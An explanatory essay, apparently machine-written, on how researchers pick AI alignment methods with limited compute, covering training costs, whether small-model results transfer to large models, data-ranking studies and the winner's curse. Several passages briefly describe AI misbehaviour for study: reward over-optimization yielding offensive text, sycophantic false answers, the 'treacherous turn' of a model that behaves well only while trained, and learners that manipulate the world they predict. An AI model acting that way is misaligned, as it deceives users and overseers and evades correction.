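# Choosing Alignment Methods Under Limited Compute: Small Experiments and Methods That Depend on Scale

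## Many candidate methods, few large training runs

AI alignment is the branch of machine-learning research on making AI models behave as their developers intend. An alignment method is a procedure for training, supervising or inspecting a model for this purpose. Researchers think of far more methods than they can try on the largest models, because one training run of a large model can cost as much as thousands of runs of a small one. They therefore have to choose which methods to try on large models, and much of the evidence for that choice comes from models much smaller than the target model, the one on which the method ultimately has to work.

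The best-known alignment method trains a model on human preferences. People read pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. Stiennon and colleagues used this method in 2020 to summarize Reddit posts. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) recounts that the model's summaries were better than the ones the posters had written. But when the researchers optimized too hard for the reward model's score, the model produced repetitive and offensive text, and they had to add a penalty for straying far from the human examples.

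Other methods are designed for future models that are more capable than the people who check their work. Researchers can imitate that situation today by training a large model on labels from a smaller, weaker one. They then measure whether the large model copies the weaker model's mistakes or outperforms it.

Inspection methods instead use the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. A researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations to detect, for example, when the model is about to assert something it internally represents as false.

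### What a training run costs

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Small research models have a few million parameters, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, had 175 billion. Developers set the parameters in two stages. In pretraining, the training procedure repeatedly adjusts them on an enormous body of text to make the correct next token slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a much smaller, more selective set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Most alignment training happens during fine-tuning, though some methods change the pretraining data.

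Compute is the amount of arithmetic all this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, that is, single additions or multiplications. "Scale" bundles a model's size in parameters together with the data and compute that go into training it. A standard approximation for training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. To process a token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations.

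A larger model needs more text to make good use of its size, so training compute grows faster than the number of parameters. The usual advice, which goes back to work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is to increase parameters and data at the same rate. Because the formula multiplies the two, compute then grows with the square of model size. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, takes a hundred times as many.

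Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) work out what this means for an experimenter in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Their model sizes double from 4 million parameters upward, and each doubling quadruples the compute needed for pretraining. A model of 134 million parameters is about three doublings below one of a billion, so 64 of the smaller runs use about as much compute as one larger run. The last column below applies the same formula to fine-tuning on a dataset of fixed size, where only the number of parameters changes.

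| Model size | Pretraining runs for the price of one at 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning runs on a fixed dataset for the price of one at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 134 million | 64 | 8 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 32 |
| 4 million | 65,536 | 256 |

Suppose a team wants to test 20 changes to the pretraining data. If it trains three models for each change and three for an unmodified baseline, to average out the effect of the random starting point, it needs 63 runs. At 134 million parameters, all 63 together take slightly less compute than one run at a billion. If the 20 ideas were instead variants of fine-tuning, on the same dataset at every size, the 63 small runs would take about as much compute as eight large ones, so the case for small runs would be much weaker. It would be weaker still if someone else had already trained a good pretrained model that the team could use. On the other hand,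 methods based on reinforcement learning take more compute than the simple formula implies, because the model has to generate many answers for scoring.

The ratios also somewhat overstate how much compute small models save. Every run depends on hyperparameters, the settings the researcher chooses beforehand, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). Lourie and colleagues trained models with randomly drawn settings and counted how many came close to the lowest prediction error found at that size. The share rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings on a tiny model may therefore reject a good idea because of a bad learning rate, and some of the saved compute has to go to searching for better settings. Still, the smallest models Lourie and colleagues used train in under an hour on a single graphics processor,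 so many university groups could do hundreds of runs.

Citing earlier cost studies, Lourie and colleagues write that most of the cost of developing a model comes from experiments rather than the final training run. Alignment experiments compete with the rest of this work for the same processors.

### How much compute safety research gets

The best-documented case of that competition is at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. At the same time, it pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. In May 2024, days after both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in *Fortune*, reported that the team never got the promised resources, according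 to people familiar with its work. Quartz, summarising the report, added that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not immediately comment. It later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, which leaves open to dispute which work should count towards it.

A later *New Yorker* investigation reported that the team received 1 to 2% of compute, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. The figure is second-hand, and both it and the *Fortune* account rely on people inside or close to one company, so it is not a reliable industry average. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023, and the company kept buying processors, so even full delivery would have been a shrinking share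 of the total.

Researchers outside the large companies were limited by access as much as by money. In 2021 Cotra observed that the kind of experiment she recommended had only just become possible, and mostly only inside industry laboratories. Outside researchers can now download and fine-tune capable models with public parameters, but they still cannot repeat a frontier model's pretraining to see what effect a different method would have had.

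### Three ways to choose

One response is to screen every idea on small models and promote the best performers to a larger test. This suits a field with many ideas and little money, and it lets a team repeat each run often enough to tell an effect from noise. However, it works only if results on the small model predict results on the large one. Also, the more ideas a team screens, the more likely it is that the top score is due to luck.

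A team that works with large models from the start avoids most of the extrapolation. It tests its ideas on the most capable model it can get, where the behaviour it is worried about is more likely to appear. But it can test only a few ideas. With money for three runs, it has to choose three by argument or taste, and it will seldom be able to run any of them twice.

A team can instead compare each method with a baseline at several model sizes and choose the one whose advantage grows with scale, even if that method loses on the smallest model. Cotra's proposal included a version of this. She wanted researchers to argue, or show by experiment, that overseeing a model 10 or 100 times bigger would not take much more human effort. This approach assumes that the trend continues beyond the largest size tested, which nobody can check without training a larger model.

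In practice, teams mix these approaches. A team might screen methods at 34 million parameters, look for a trend up to a billion, and save one large run for the most promising one. How to split the budget between those stages is a separate problem. But the approaches rest on different beliefs about what small experiments can show, and in 2021 two researchers argued about those beliefs.

### Toy models or large models: an exchange from 2021

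Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, but wrote her essay in a personal capacity. She recommended that alignment researchers take existing large models that could already outperform some people at some task and work out how to get them to perform it as well as they can. Her example was GPT-3, which had learned a lot about medicine but, when asked about symptoms, would often imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. She suggested starting with models well above a billion parameters, "the larger the better", because a larger model is more likely to surpass its overseers at something interesting.

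Cotra contrasted this with work on "gridworlds and games", in which researchers demonstrate an alignment failure in a small artificial setting, usually a simple game, and try to fix it there. She thought work on large models was more likely to carry over to more capable systems, partly because large models are so unwieldy that researchers would have to deal with messy details they would not have foreseen.

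A commenter who admitted to having only skimmed the essay objected that Cotra had understated the value of an important alternative, which was to build toy models of the phenomena that matter and study those. He was probably David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, since he linked to a paper as "my work" and Krueger is its lead and corresponding author. He noted that studying toy models is popular in machine learning and that leading figures such as Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, consider it undervalued. As an example, he proposed building toy models of "inaccessible information", roughly, information that a model has but its overseers can't easily get out of it, and then trying to devise methods of extracting it. He thought such work was about as valuable as the experiments Cotra had in mind, and much cheaper.

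The paper he linked to, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), uses a toy model to study systems that improve their score by changing the world they make predictions about. (Leike later co-led the team at OpenAI.) A news recommender, for instance, can raise its accuracy by learning what its readers like, or by turning them into readers who are easier to predict. In the toy model, a learner predicts two random quantities at each step. Both average zero, so the most accurate guess at that step is zero for each. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of the quantities, it loses accuracy now, and the other quantity stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict.

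Learners that used ordinary gradient training did not exploit the trick. The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning hyperparameters that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to exploit the trick had lower errors when compared, so the procedure copied them and the exploitation could spread, even though the scoring rule had not changed. In a realistic recommender, a learner might fail to exploit readers because the incentive was absent, or because the learner was too weak or had trained too briefly to learn how. Krueger and colleagues chose environments simple enough to rule out the last two explanations.

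In reply to the comment, Cotra said that her case was broad and rested on a general intuition, but one she would bet on, that practising on something as close as possible to the real task tends to help. Her essay had listed three benefits of working with large models: practical know-how and infrastructure, more helpful AI systems in the years before very capable ones arrive, and a chance of finding or confirming a long-term solution. She thought toy demonstrations were less likely to bring the first two. They might also miss some routes to a long-term solution, because a workable solution may depend on details of how large models behave. She granted that large models take more time and money and that a toy environment is sometimes the sensible choice. Other things being equal, though, she expected demonstrations at scale to be more likely to keep working for superintelligent systems.

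The commenter replied that the two approaches were complementary. A typical good machine learning paper states an intuition, demonstrates it in a simple formal model, and then shows the effect on real data. If researchers skip to the real data, too many other factors could explain a positive result, so it is weaker evidence for the idea. He thought researchers had skipped ahead rather often in deep learning, where people had cared more about performance than explanation.

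The two worried about somewhat different errors, he about misreading why a method worked and she about trusting a method that would stop working in another setting. A researcher can avoid one error and still make the other. Neither gave a count of how often results from small settings had held up in large ones, and in 2021 there were few cases to count.

The 2020 paper contains a small piece of evidence, however, and it cuts both ways. When Krueger and colleagues moved from the two-number problem to a simulated news recommender, the failure came along: population-based training made readers' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The remedy did not. It consisted of rotating the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to profit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simplest environments and did not work well in the recommender,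 which was itself still a toy. (The step there was from a simple environment to a richer one, which is not the same as a step from a small language model to a large one. A small language model at least shares its architecture and the general kind of data with the target model, and a two-number prediction problem shares neither.)

### The sceptical view

Some researchers think the choice matters less than it seems, because we can learn little about far more capable systems from experiments on present ones, whatever their size. This view is common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the theory of AI alignment since long before the current generation of models. The general argument is that an experiment adds almost nothing if it confirms what theory already confidently predicts, and that if theory offers no confident prediction, there is usually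 some reason to doubt that the result would carry over to a much more capable system.

Even the sceptics at MIRI have shown interest in experiments that reveal one part of a mechanism, such as finding out what a model actually learned when its trainers wanted it to avoid describing violence. They object that nothing resembles the full problem until systems are nearly capable enough to be dangerous.

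Cotra addressed the best-known instance, the "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training because it recognises that it is being trained, then causes harm afterwards. She conceded that her proposed projects were not designed to uncover this. But she argued that minor forms of the behaviour would probably appear before the full-blown form, that researchers with experience of large models would be better placed to find and study them, and that a good part of the risk came from more mundane failures.

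Other defenders of experiments argue more broadly that only testing shows which ideas fail. A theoretical objection typically establishes that a method breaks in the worst case, and the networks people train may not be the worst case. The answers to some obvious questions have also been hard to predict. Machine-learning researchers disagreed beforehand about whether larger models would cope better or worse with inputs unlike their training data, and some of those who expected "worse" have since said they were wrong. The sceptics did not dispute that the outcome was hard to foresee, but they denied that they would have learned anything about alignment from either answer.

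The central question seems to be whether a small experiment's result will hold for larger models, and it affects passes and failures differently. If a method fails on today's models for a reason that more capability would make worse, the experiment has saved the compute a larger trial would have used. A pass is weaker evidence, because the failure that matters may not yet occur at the size tested. Some failures also make a method look worse than it would on a larger model. For example, a method that relies on a model criticising its own answers can fail on a small model simply because the model is a poor critic.

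### What "does it transfer?" can mean

A result transfers if it holds on the target model, but people use "transfer" to mean at least four different things. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters gives false answers to please the user in 40% of test conversations. Method A reduces the rate to 20%, and method B reduces it to 30%. On a target model with 10 billion parameters, the rate without either method is also 40%, but A reduces it to 35% and B to 25%.

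Two researchers could report these results accurately and still disagree about whether the small experiment transferred. The failure occurs at both sizes, and each method helps at both. But A's benefit shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5 while B's grows from 10 to 15, which reverses their ranking.

The first question is whether the failure exists at both sizes, because researchers can't test whether a method fixes a failure the model doesn't have. A small model may be unable to deceive anyone, and a large one may no longer make errors that came from incompetence. The second question is whether the method helps at both sizes. The remedy that worked on two numbers did not work on the news recommender.

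A team that screens methods on small models mainly needs the methods' ranking to hold on the target model. It can tolerate some errors in the ranking if the best method for the target model is among the few it selects. But the ranking can hold perfectly while every effect shrinks to almost nothing, in which case even the best method is useless. A developer deciding whether a safeguard is good enough to rely on needs to know the size of its effect on the target model.

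The ranking question is the easiest of these to quantify. Researchers train models with each option at a small and a large size, then compute the decision accuracy, which is the share of pairs of options in which the same option wins at both sizes.

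## How well small training runs rank competing choices

The best measurements of decision accuracy come from studies of pretraining, mostly of the choice of pretraining data. A developer can change the dataset, keep everything else fixed, and score all the resulting models on the same tests. These studies compare datasets and network designs rather than alignment methods, so their results apply to alignment only by analogy.

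Suppose a team trains a small and a large model on each of four datasets. On the same test, the small models trained on datasets A, B, C and D score 41, 39, 36 and 33%, and the large models score 58, 60, 52 and 47%. The four datasets give six pairs to compare.

| Pair | Winner at small size | Winner at large size | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A (41 to 39) | B (60 to 58) | no |
| A and C | A (41 to 36) | A (58 to 52) | yes |
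| A and D | A (41 to 33) | A (58 to 47) | yes |
| B and C | B (39 to 36) | B (60 to 52) | yes |
| B and D | B (39 to 33) | B (60 to 47) | yes |
| C and D | C (36 to 33) | C (52 to 47) | yes |

The two sizes agree on five of the six pairs, so decision accuracy is 83%. Random guessing would average 50%. Decision accuracy counts every pair equally, no matter how much a wrong ranking would lower the large model's score. Here the only disagreement is about first place, so a team that followed the small models would train its large model on A and lose two points. If the disagreement had been about C and D instead, decision accuracy would still be 83%, but the team would have lost nothing.

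### Twenty-five datasets at fourteen sizes

Developers who choose a dataset using small training runs usually check the choice by training one large model on it. That doesn't show whether a rejected dataset would have done better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained large models on the rejected datasets too. Their 25 pretraining datasets were well-known web collections and variants of these with code or Reddit posts removed, with a stricter quality filter, or with two collections mixed in different proportions. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the data. That makes 1,050 models, and the project took about 820,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

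The researchers scored the models on ten multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. For each pair of datasets, they counted the one with the higher average score over three runs at a billion parameters as the true winner. They averaged because changing only the random seed could make scores at that size vary with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

Ranking the datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. Each of these small runs used roughly 2% of the compute of a large one. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the small models ranked about 60 pairs incorrectly. Some of those pairs must have been close to ties, given how similar some of the variants were, and choosing the wrong dataset matters little when the two are nearly equal. Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold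 increase in compute.

The average hides large differences between tests. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ranked the datasets usefully with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, did no better than chance until Magnusson and colleagues used partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves. HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, was uninformative up to a certain amount of compute and then improved steadily. A team that screened its datasets on BoolQ using small runs would have chosen no better than chance, and could not have known this from the small-scale scores alone.

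Instead of ranking at one size, a team can fit a scaling law to several small sizes for each dataset and compare the predictions for the large size. Magnusson and colleagues did this in two steps. The first formula predicts the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from the compute C:

loss = A / C^α + E

The second converts loss into test accuracy with an S-shaped curve, since accuracy starts near the guessing rate, climbs, and levels off. The researchers fit all the constants separately for each dataset. None of the eight versions they tried made better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same compute. In principle the fitted curves should do better, because they can predict that one dataset's curve will cross another's. The curves did cross often, but the researchers found it hard to tell real crossings from noise. The method likely did no better because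 fitting several constants to a few noisy points adds about as much error as the extra information removes.

The 80% figure comes from a narrow range of training runs. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual compute-optimal amount, and the largest had a billion parameters. Going from 150 million parameters to a billion is an increase by a factor of about seven, and a laboratory that screens ideas for a frontier model has to extrapolate much further.

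### Why some tests rank better than others

Some of the difference between ARC Easy and BoolQ can be measured in advance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reused the DataDecide models, among others, to measure the signal and noise of each of 30 benchmarks. The signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few training checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals), also divided by the average.

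If 25 small models score between 30 and 40% on a benchmark, and each model's score varies by 0.7 points from one checkpoint to the next, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 / 0.7, or about 14. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated with decision accuracy at 0.79, so it accounts for a little over 60% of the variation in accuracy. Neither the spread between models nor the variation between checkpoints predicted decision accuracy by itself, which makes sense because a benchmark ranks models reliably only when the differences between their scores are large relative to the noise.

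The noise that matters in a comparison is the variation in scores when a model is retrained with another seed. To test whether variation between checkpoints tracks this noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models of one billion parameters each, ten with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the retrained models also tended to vary more across a single model's checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86 for the two sets). A team can therefore estimate the noise from the checkpoints of runs it has already done.

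Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints can also reduce noise. This raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3% when 60-million-parameter models were used to predict the billion-parameter ranking. Dropping noisy subject tests from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, helped too. The 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios ranked datasets 2.6 percentage points more accurately than the whole exam did. Many of the noisy subjects were bad tests. An earlier audit had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

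The largest gains came when Heineman and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, adjusted for its length. Benchmarks normally record whether the model's answer is right. A small model may fail every problem in a mathematics test and still give the correct solutions a higher probability after training on better data. The table shows decision accuracy when results from 150-million-parameter models are used to predict the ranking at one billion parameters.

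| Benchmark | Usual score | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average score over all 30 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

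Part of this improvement comes from a change in what the small models are predicting. Heineman and colleagues rank the small and large models by the same score, so the right-hand column concerns which dataset makes the large model give correct solutions more probability, not which makes it solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues had tested the two separately. When they scored small models by probability and large ones by ordinary accuracy, predictions for the programming tests still improved to about 80% correct, but those for the same two mathematics tests stayed near chance. The mathematics predictions passed 80% only when they scored the large models by probability as well, and they left open whether that change is justified.

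Anyone who screens alignment methods would face the same trade-off. Counting harmful or dishonest answers scores each answer as all-or-nothing, as accuracy does, and if a small model hardly ever produces the failure, the methods will all score about the same. The probability the model gives to a harmful answer varies more smoothly and would probably rank the methods more consistently. But a developer wants to know how often the large model misbehaves, and a method that lowers the probability of one bad answer might not change that rate much.

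### Small and large models react alike to data

A smooth score also shows that models too weak to pass a test can carry information about it. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets. Six came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and an automatic procedure selected the text for the other four. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets to see whether the training sets that gave small models a low loss also did so for large ones.

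The losses of 57-million-parameter models correlated strongly with those of the largest models, which had trained with 175 times more compute. On HellaSwag and another test of common-sense reasoning, the correlation held even when the small models' answers were no better than random guesses. The smallest models' losses, from training with 370 times less compute than the largest, still correlated well with the largest models' losses on four of the six test sets. The correlation was weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions. Small and large models also reacted alike to a change of training data on most individual HellaSwag questions, but less so on SQuAD.

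Khaddaj and colleagues also used models of different sizes to choose training text for a 760-million-parameter model, aiming to improve its performance on SQuAD and on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. Text chosen with any of these models gave better results than randomly chosen text, but the benefit began to shrink once the choosing model had about a quarter of the final model's compute.

These correlations sound more reassuring than 80% of pairs, but the ten training sets differed a good deal, which made them easier to rank. A model trained on encyclopedia articles, for example, will predict encyclopedia-like text better than one trained on something else at almost any size. A few large differences like this can produce a high correlation even when close competitors change places, and a team choosing between two versions of the same filter is comparing close competitors.

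### One learning rate for every option

In all the studies so far, researchers use the same hyperparameters for every dataset within each model size, so that only the data differ. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this convention can determine which dataset wins. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a well-known web dataset, and another on a version of DCLM with more repeated text removed. The original gave better results on both loss and downstream tests at one learning rate, but the version with less repeated text did better at a slightly higher rate, also within the range practitioners normally use.

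A calculation for a single training step shows how this can happen. An update with learning rate η changes the loss on the test data by approximately

−η × (alignment) + ½η² × (curvature).

Alignment measures how far the update points in a direction that also helps on the test data, and curvature measures how quickly that benefit wears off as the step gets longer. Suppose a step of size η improves the loss by 3η − 50η² with dataset A and by 2η − 10η² with dataset B (invented numbers). At η = 0.01, A improves the loss by 0.025 and B by 0.019. At η = 0.03, A improves it by 0.045 and B by 0.051. The ranking reverses at η = 0.025.

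The company that trains the large model will tune the hyperparameters to the dataset it chooses, so Wang and colleagues think the right target is each dataset's best result after its own tuning. Measuring that for 23 datasets took more than 20,000 training runs. At the usual learning rates, the small models' ranking of the datasets correlated below 0.75 with the tuned larger models' ranking. When they cut the small models' learning rate to between a tenth and a hundredth of the usual value, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three families of small model tested. At such a low rate the η² term almost vanishes, so the ranking depends on alignment alone, which seems to change little with model size. They prove a version of this result for a simplified kind of network, but not for the networks people use.

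The very low learning rate leaves the small models badly undertrained, but that doesn't matter if the team only needs a ranking. It also saves the team from tuning every option separately. Wang and colleagues object that DataDecide trained its large models with one set of hyperparameters across all the datasets. Its 80% therefore describes agreement between untuned small models and untuned large ones, and the figure might be different for tuned large models. The objection applies fairly directly to alignment training. Two fine-tuning methods rarely work best at the same learning rate, so researchers who tune their own method but not the baseline can make their method appear to win. These pretraining experiments didn't test whether a very low learning rate would also rank fine-tuning methods correctly.

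### Scaling laws and badly tuned small models

The best-known error of this sort concerned the scaling laws themselves. The usual form predicts loss from the number of parameters p and the number of training tokens d:

loss = floor + A / p^a + B / d^b

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow. Once researchers have estimated the five constants from small runs, they can work out how best to divide a larger compute budget between parameters and data.

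In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. Developers followed this advice and trained GPT-3 and other large models of the time on too little text for their size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, which is now the usual advice. According to Lourie and colleagues, Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement in 2024 to details of method: which parameters to count, how long to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and whether to tune the hyperparameters separately at each size. These choices matter most for small models, so errors in the small runs skewed the whole fitted trend.

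Many researchers concluded that models below about 100 million parameters are too small to trust. Lourie and colleagues disagree, and attribute most of the unreliability to tuning. They trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with random values for the learning rate, the batch size (how much text goes into each update) and five other settings. At 4 million parameters they tried 867 combinations. The shares of good settings given earlier, 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million, are the percentages of runs whose loss was within 0.1 bits per character of the best at that size.

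Those percentages translate into odds. Someone who tries four random settings at 4 million parameters has a 28% chance of hitting at least one good one. At 134 million the same four tries give a 73% chance, and it takes 16 tries on the smaller model to match that. Now suppose the researcher is comparing two methods and tunes each with four tries. At the small size there is a fair chance that exactly one of them gets a good setting, and that method will win whatever its merits. (The odds depend on the ranges searched, and these were wide: the learning rates spanned a factor of 10,000. An experienced researcher would start from a narrower range and do better.)

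Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of up to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on larger ones. The results depended heavily on how many settings they tried at each size. With four, no law was visible. With 16, the law was still too blurred to estimate, and with 64 it was clear but predicted poorly. With 256, it became accurate. Other disputed choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training made the predictions much more precise, but a law appeared without it.

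Larger models are less sensitive to hyperparameter settings, partly because fewer settings matter. Lourie and colleagues used the spread of their results to estimate the effective number of hyperparameters, roughly the number of independent directions in which changing the settings makes the loss worse. This number fell towards one as the models grew, even though the actual number of hyperparameters stayed at seven.

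Researchers still need to search for good settings on small models, because settings borrowed from larger ones can be wrong. Step Law, a published formula fitted on models of 59 million to 1 billion parameters, predicts the best learning rate from model size and the amount of training data. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models of 0.25 million to 2 million parameters and found that its predicted rates were typically four times too high. A formula of the same form fit these models, but with different constants. The tests used simple children's stories and a small vocabulary, so model size may not account for the whole discrepancy.

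Good tuning makes scaling laws visible in small runs, but it doesn't make them reliable far beyond the sizes tested. Lourie and colleagues fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it. At very large sizes, the terms A / p^a and B / d^b are close to zero, so the prediction is nearly equal to the estimated floor, which varied greatly between samples. Small models are poor evidence about the floor because their loss is still well above it.

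### A test on a question with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues tested whether careful small experiments can settle a design question by using one the field had already settled: where to put the normalization layers in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its own input, and normalization rescales the numbers so that they don't grow or shrink too much as they pass through the stack. The original 2017 design normalized after the addition ("post-norm"). A year later, other researchers moved normalization to the start of the block, before the correction is computed ("pre-norm"), which made training more stable. In 2019, an influential comparison favoured pre-norm in most settings but post-norm for translation between languages with plenty of data. A theoretical analysis largely settled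 the matter in 2020 by explaining why pre-norm trains better. Pre-norm's advantage is greatest in deep models, which take a lot of compute to experiment on.

Lourie and colleagues trained both designs at 4 million and 34 million parameters, fitted scaling laws, and held out the 134-million-parameter size to check them. They tried 128 random settings for pre-norm at each size. Post-norm was much harder to tune, so they tried about 512 for it at each of the two smaller sizes.

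Before comparing the two fitted curves, the researchers checked whether the comparison could be trusted. They first tested whether they had searched enough settings. Near the best settings, loss is bowl-shaped with some added noise, so the best scores from a random search follow a known distribution. Pre-norm's scores matched this distribution readily, while post-norm's matched it only among the very best runs. The researchers also checked whether tuning got easier as models grew. It clearly did for pre-norm but only slightly for post-norm, where many runs still clustered around a mediocre loss. Next, they confirmed that models with equal loss had similar scores on several downstream tests, whichever design they used. Finally, they checked the fitted laws against the 134-million-parameter models. The fit was excellent for pre-norm and passable for post-norm.

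Pre-norm improved faster with scale within the range tested. Beyond that range, the fitted curves predict that post-norm eventually overtakes it if each design has its own floor, with the crossing somewhere past the largest model tested, but that pre-norm stays ahead if both designs share one floor. The two versions of the fit predicted the held-out models about equally well, so the results don't establish which version is correct.

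A small error in an estimated loss floor can cause such a flip. Suppose design X has a loss of 1.00 at the largest size tested and design Y has 1.02, and the fits put their floors at 0.72 and 0.70. According to the fits, Y wins in the long run. But if the estimate for X was too high by 0.03, its floor is actually 0.69, and X wins at every size beyond the data. The estimates in the extrapolation experiment varied too widely to settle a difference that small.

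Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm anyway, because it was easier to tune at every step and did better where the laws are most reliable. Their choice was sensible and agrees with what the field concluded, but it took judgement, and they already knew the answer. A team testing a new method could look at the same two curves and reasonably choose the design that wins in the long run. The example shows that small runs can be informative about an architecture with modest compute, since the whole comparison used about as much as a handful of billion-parameter runs. It is weaker evidence that a team could have made the right choice without knowing the answer beforehand.

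### The data have to stay the same

Comparing two designs by their loss makes sense only if a lower loss means a more capable model. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same text to the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or architecture. This pattern fails when the training text changes. A model trained on a corpus without chemistry might predict ordinary web pages as well as one trained with it, but know much less chemistry. Lourie and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to experiments that change the model and hold the data fixed, and they call this perhaps the most important limitation of small-scale experiments.

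Much alignment training changes the data, and often that is its whole purpose. Developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text, add documents that describe good behaviour, or fine-tune on answers that people preferred. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may predict web text slightly worse than before, so it would rank lower if judged by loss alone.

The alternative is to measure the behaviour itself at several small sizes and extrapolate from those results, but this has a poor record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how task performance follows from pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores fitted a straight line closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. In the other 61% of cases, small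 runs can sometimes still put two methods in the right order, even if the score follows a curve or improves in a jump. But a team that draws a straight line through its small-scale results should expect to be wrong about the shape more often than not.

The data studies show that small-scale rankings can hold at larger scale without any such law. Magnusson and colleagues varied only the data, compared scores directly, and ranked about four in five pairs correctly. This gives some reason for optimism about alignment methods that choose pretraining text. It is much weaker evidence about methods that fine-tune a finished model, or about behaviour that small models don't yet show, and it comes from multiple-choice tests on models of at most a billion parameters. None of these results is enough to justify ranking alignment methods on small models. A comparable figure for alignment would need the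 same compute-intensive design: a couple of dozen methods, several model sizes, repeated seeds, and full-size runs for every method, including those that lost the small-scale comparison.

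## How a search over many methods produces false winners

A team that screens 150 alignment methods on a small model cares more about identifying the best few than about decision accuracy over all pairs. The method with the highest score is also the most likely to have been helped by chance.

In the extreme case, none of the 150 methods has any effect. The team tests each one once against a baseline, and chance alone makes the measured difference vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About two thirds of the methods will score within 2 points of the baseline, but the best will on average score 5.3 points above it, which could easily pass for a real improvement. This is called the winner's curse, because the best-scoring of many noisy trials tends to look better than it is. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's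 value. Management research also calls it "post-decision surprise" or "the optimizer's curse", according to *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025).

A common approximation for the best score among n useless methods is

expected best score ≈ σ × √(2 ln n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ln is the natural logarithm. It is accurate only for very large n. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that for four candidates it gives 1.67 standard deviations, when the correct value is about 1.03. It is still too high for 150.

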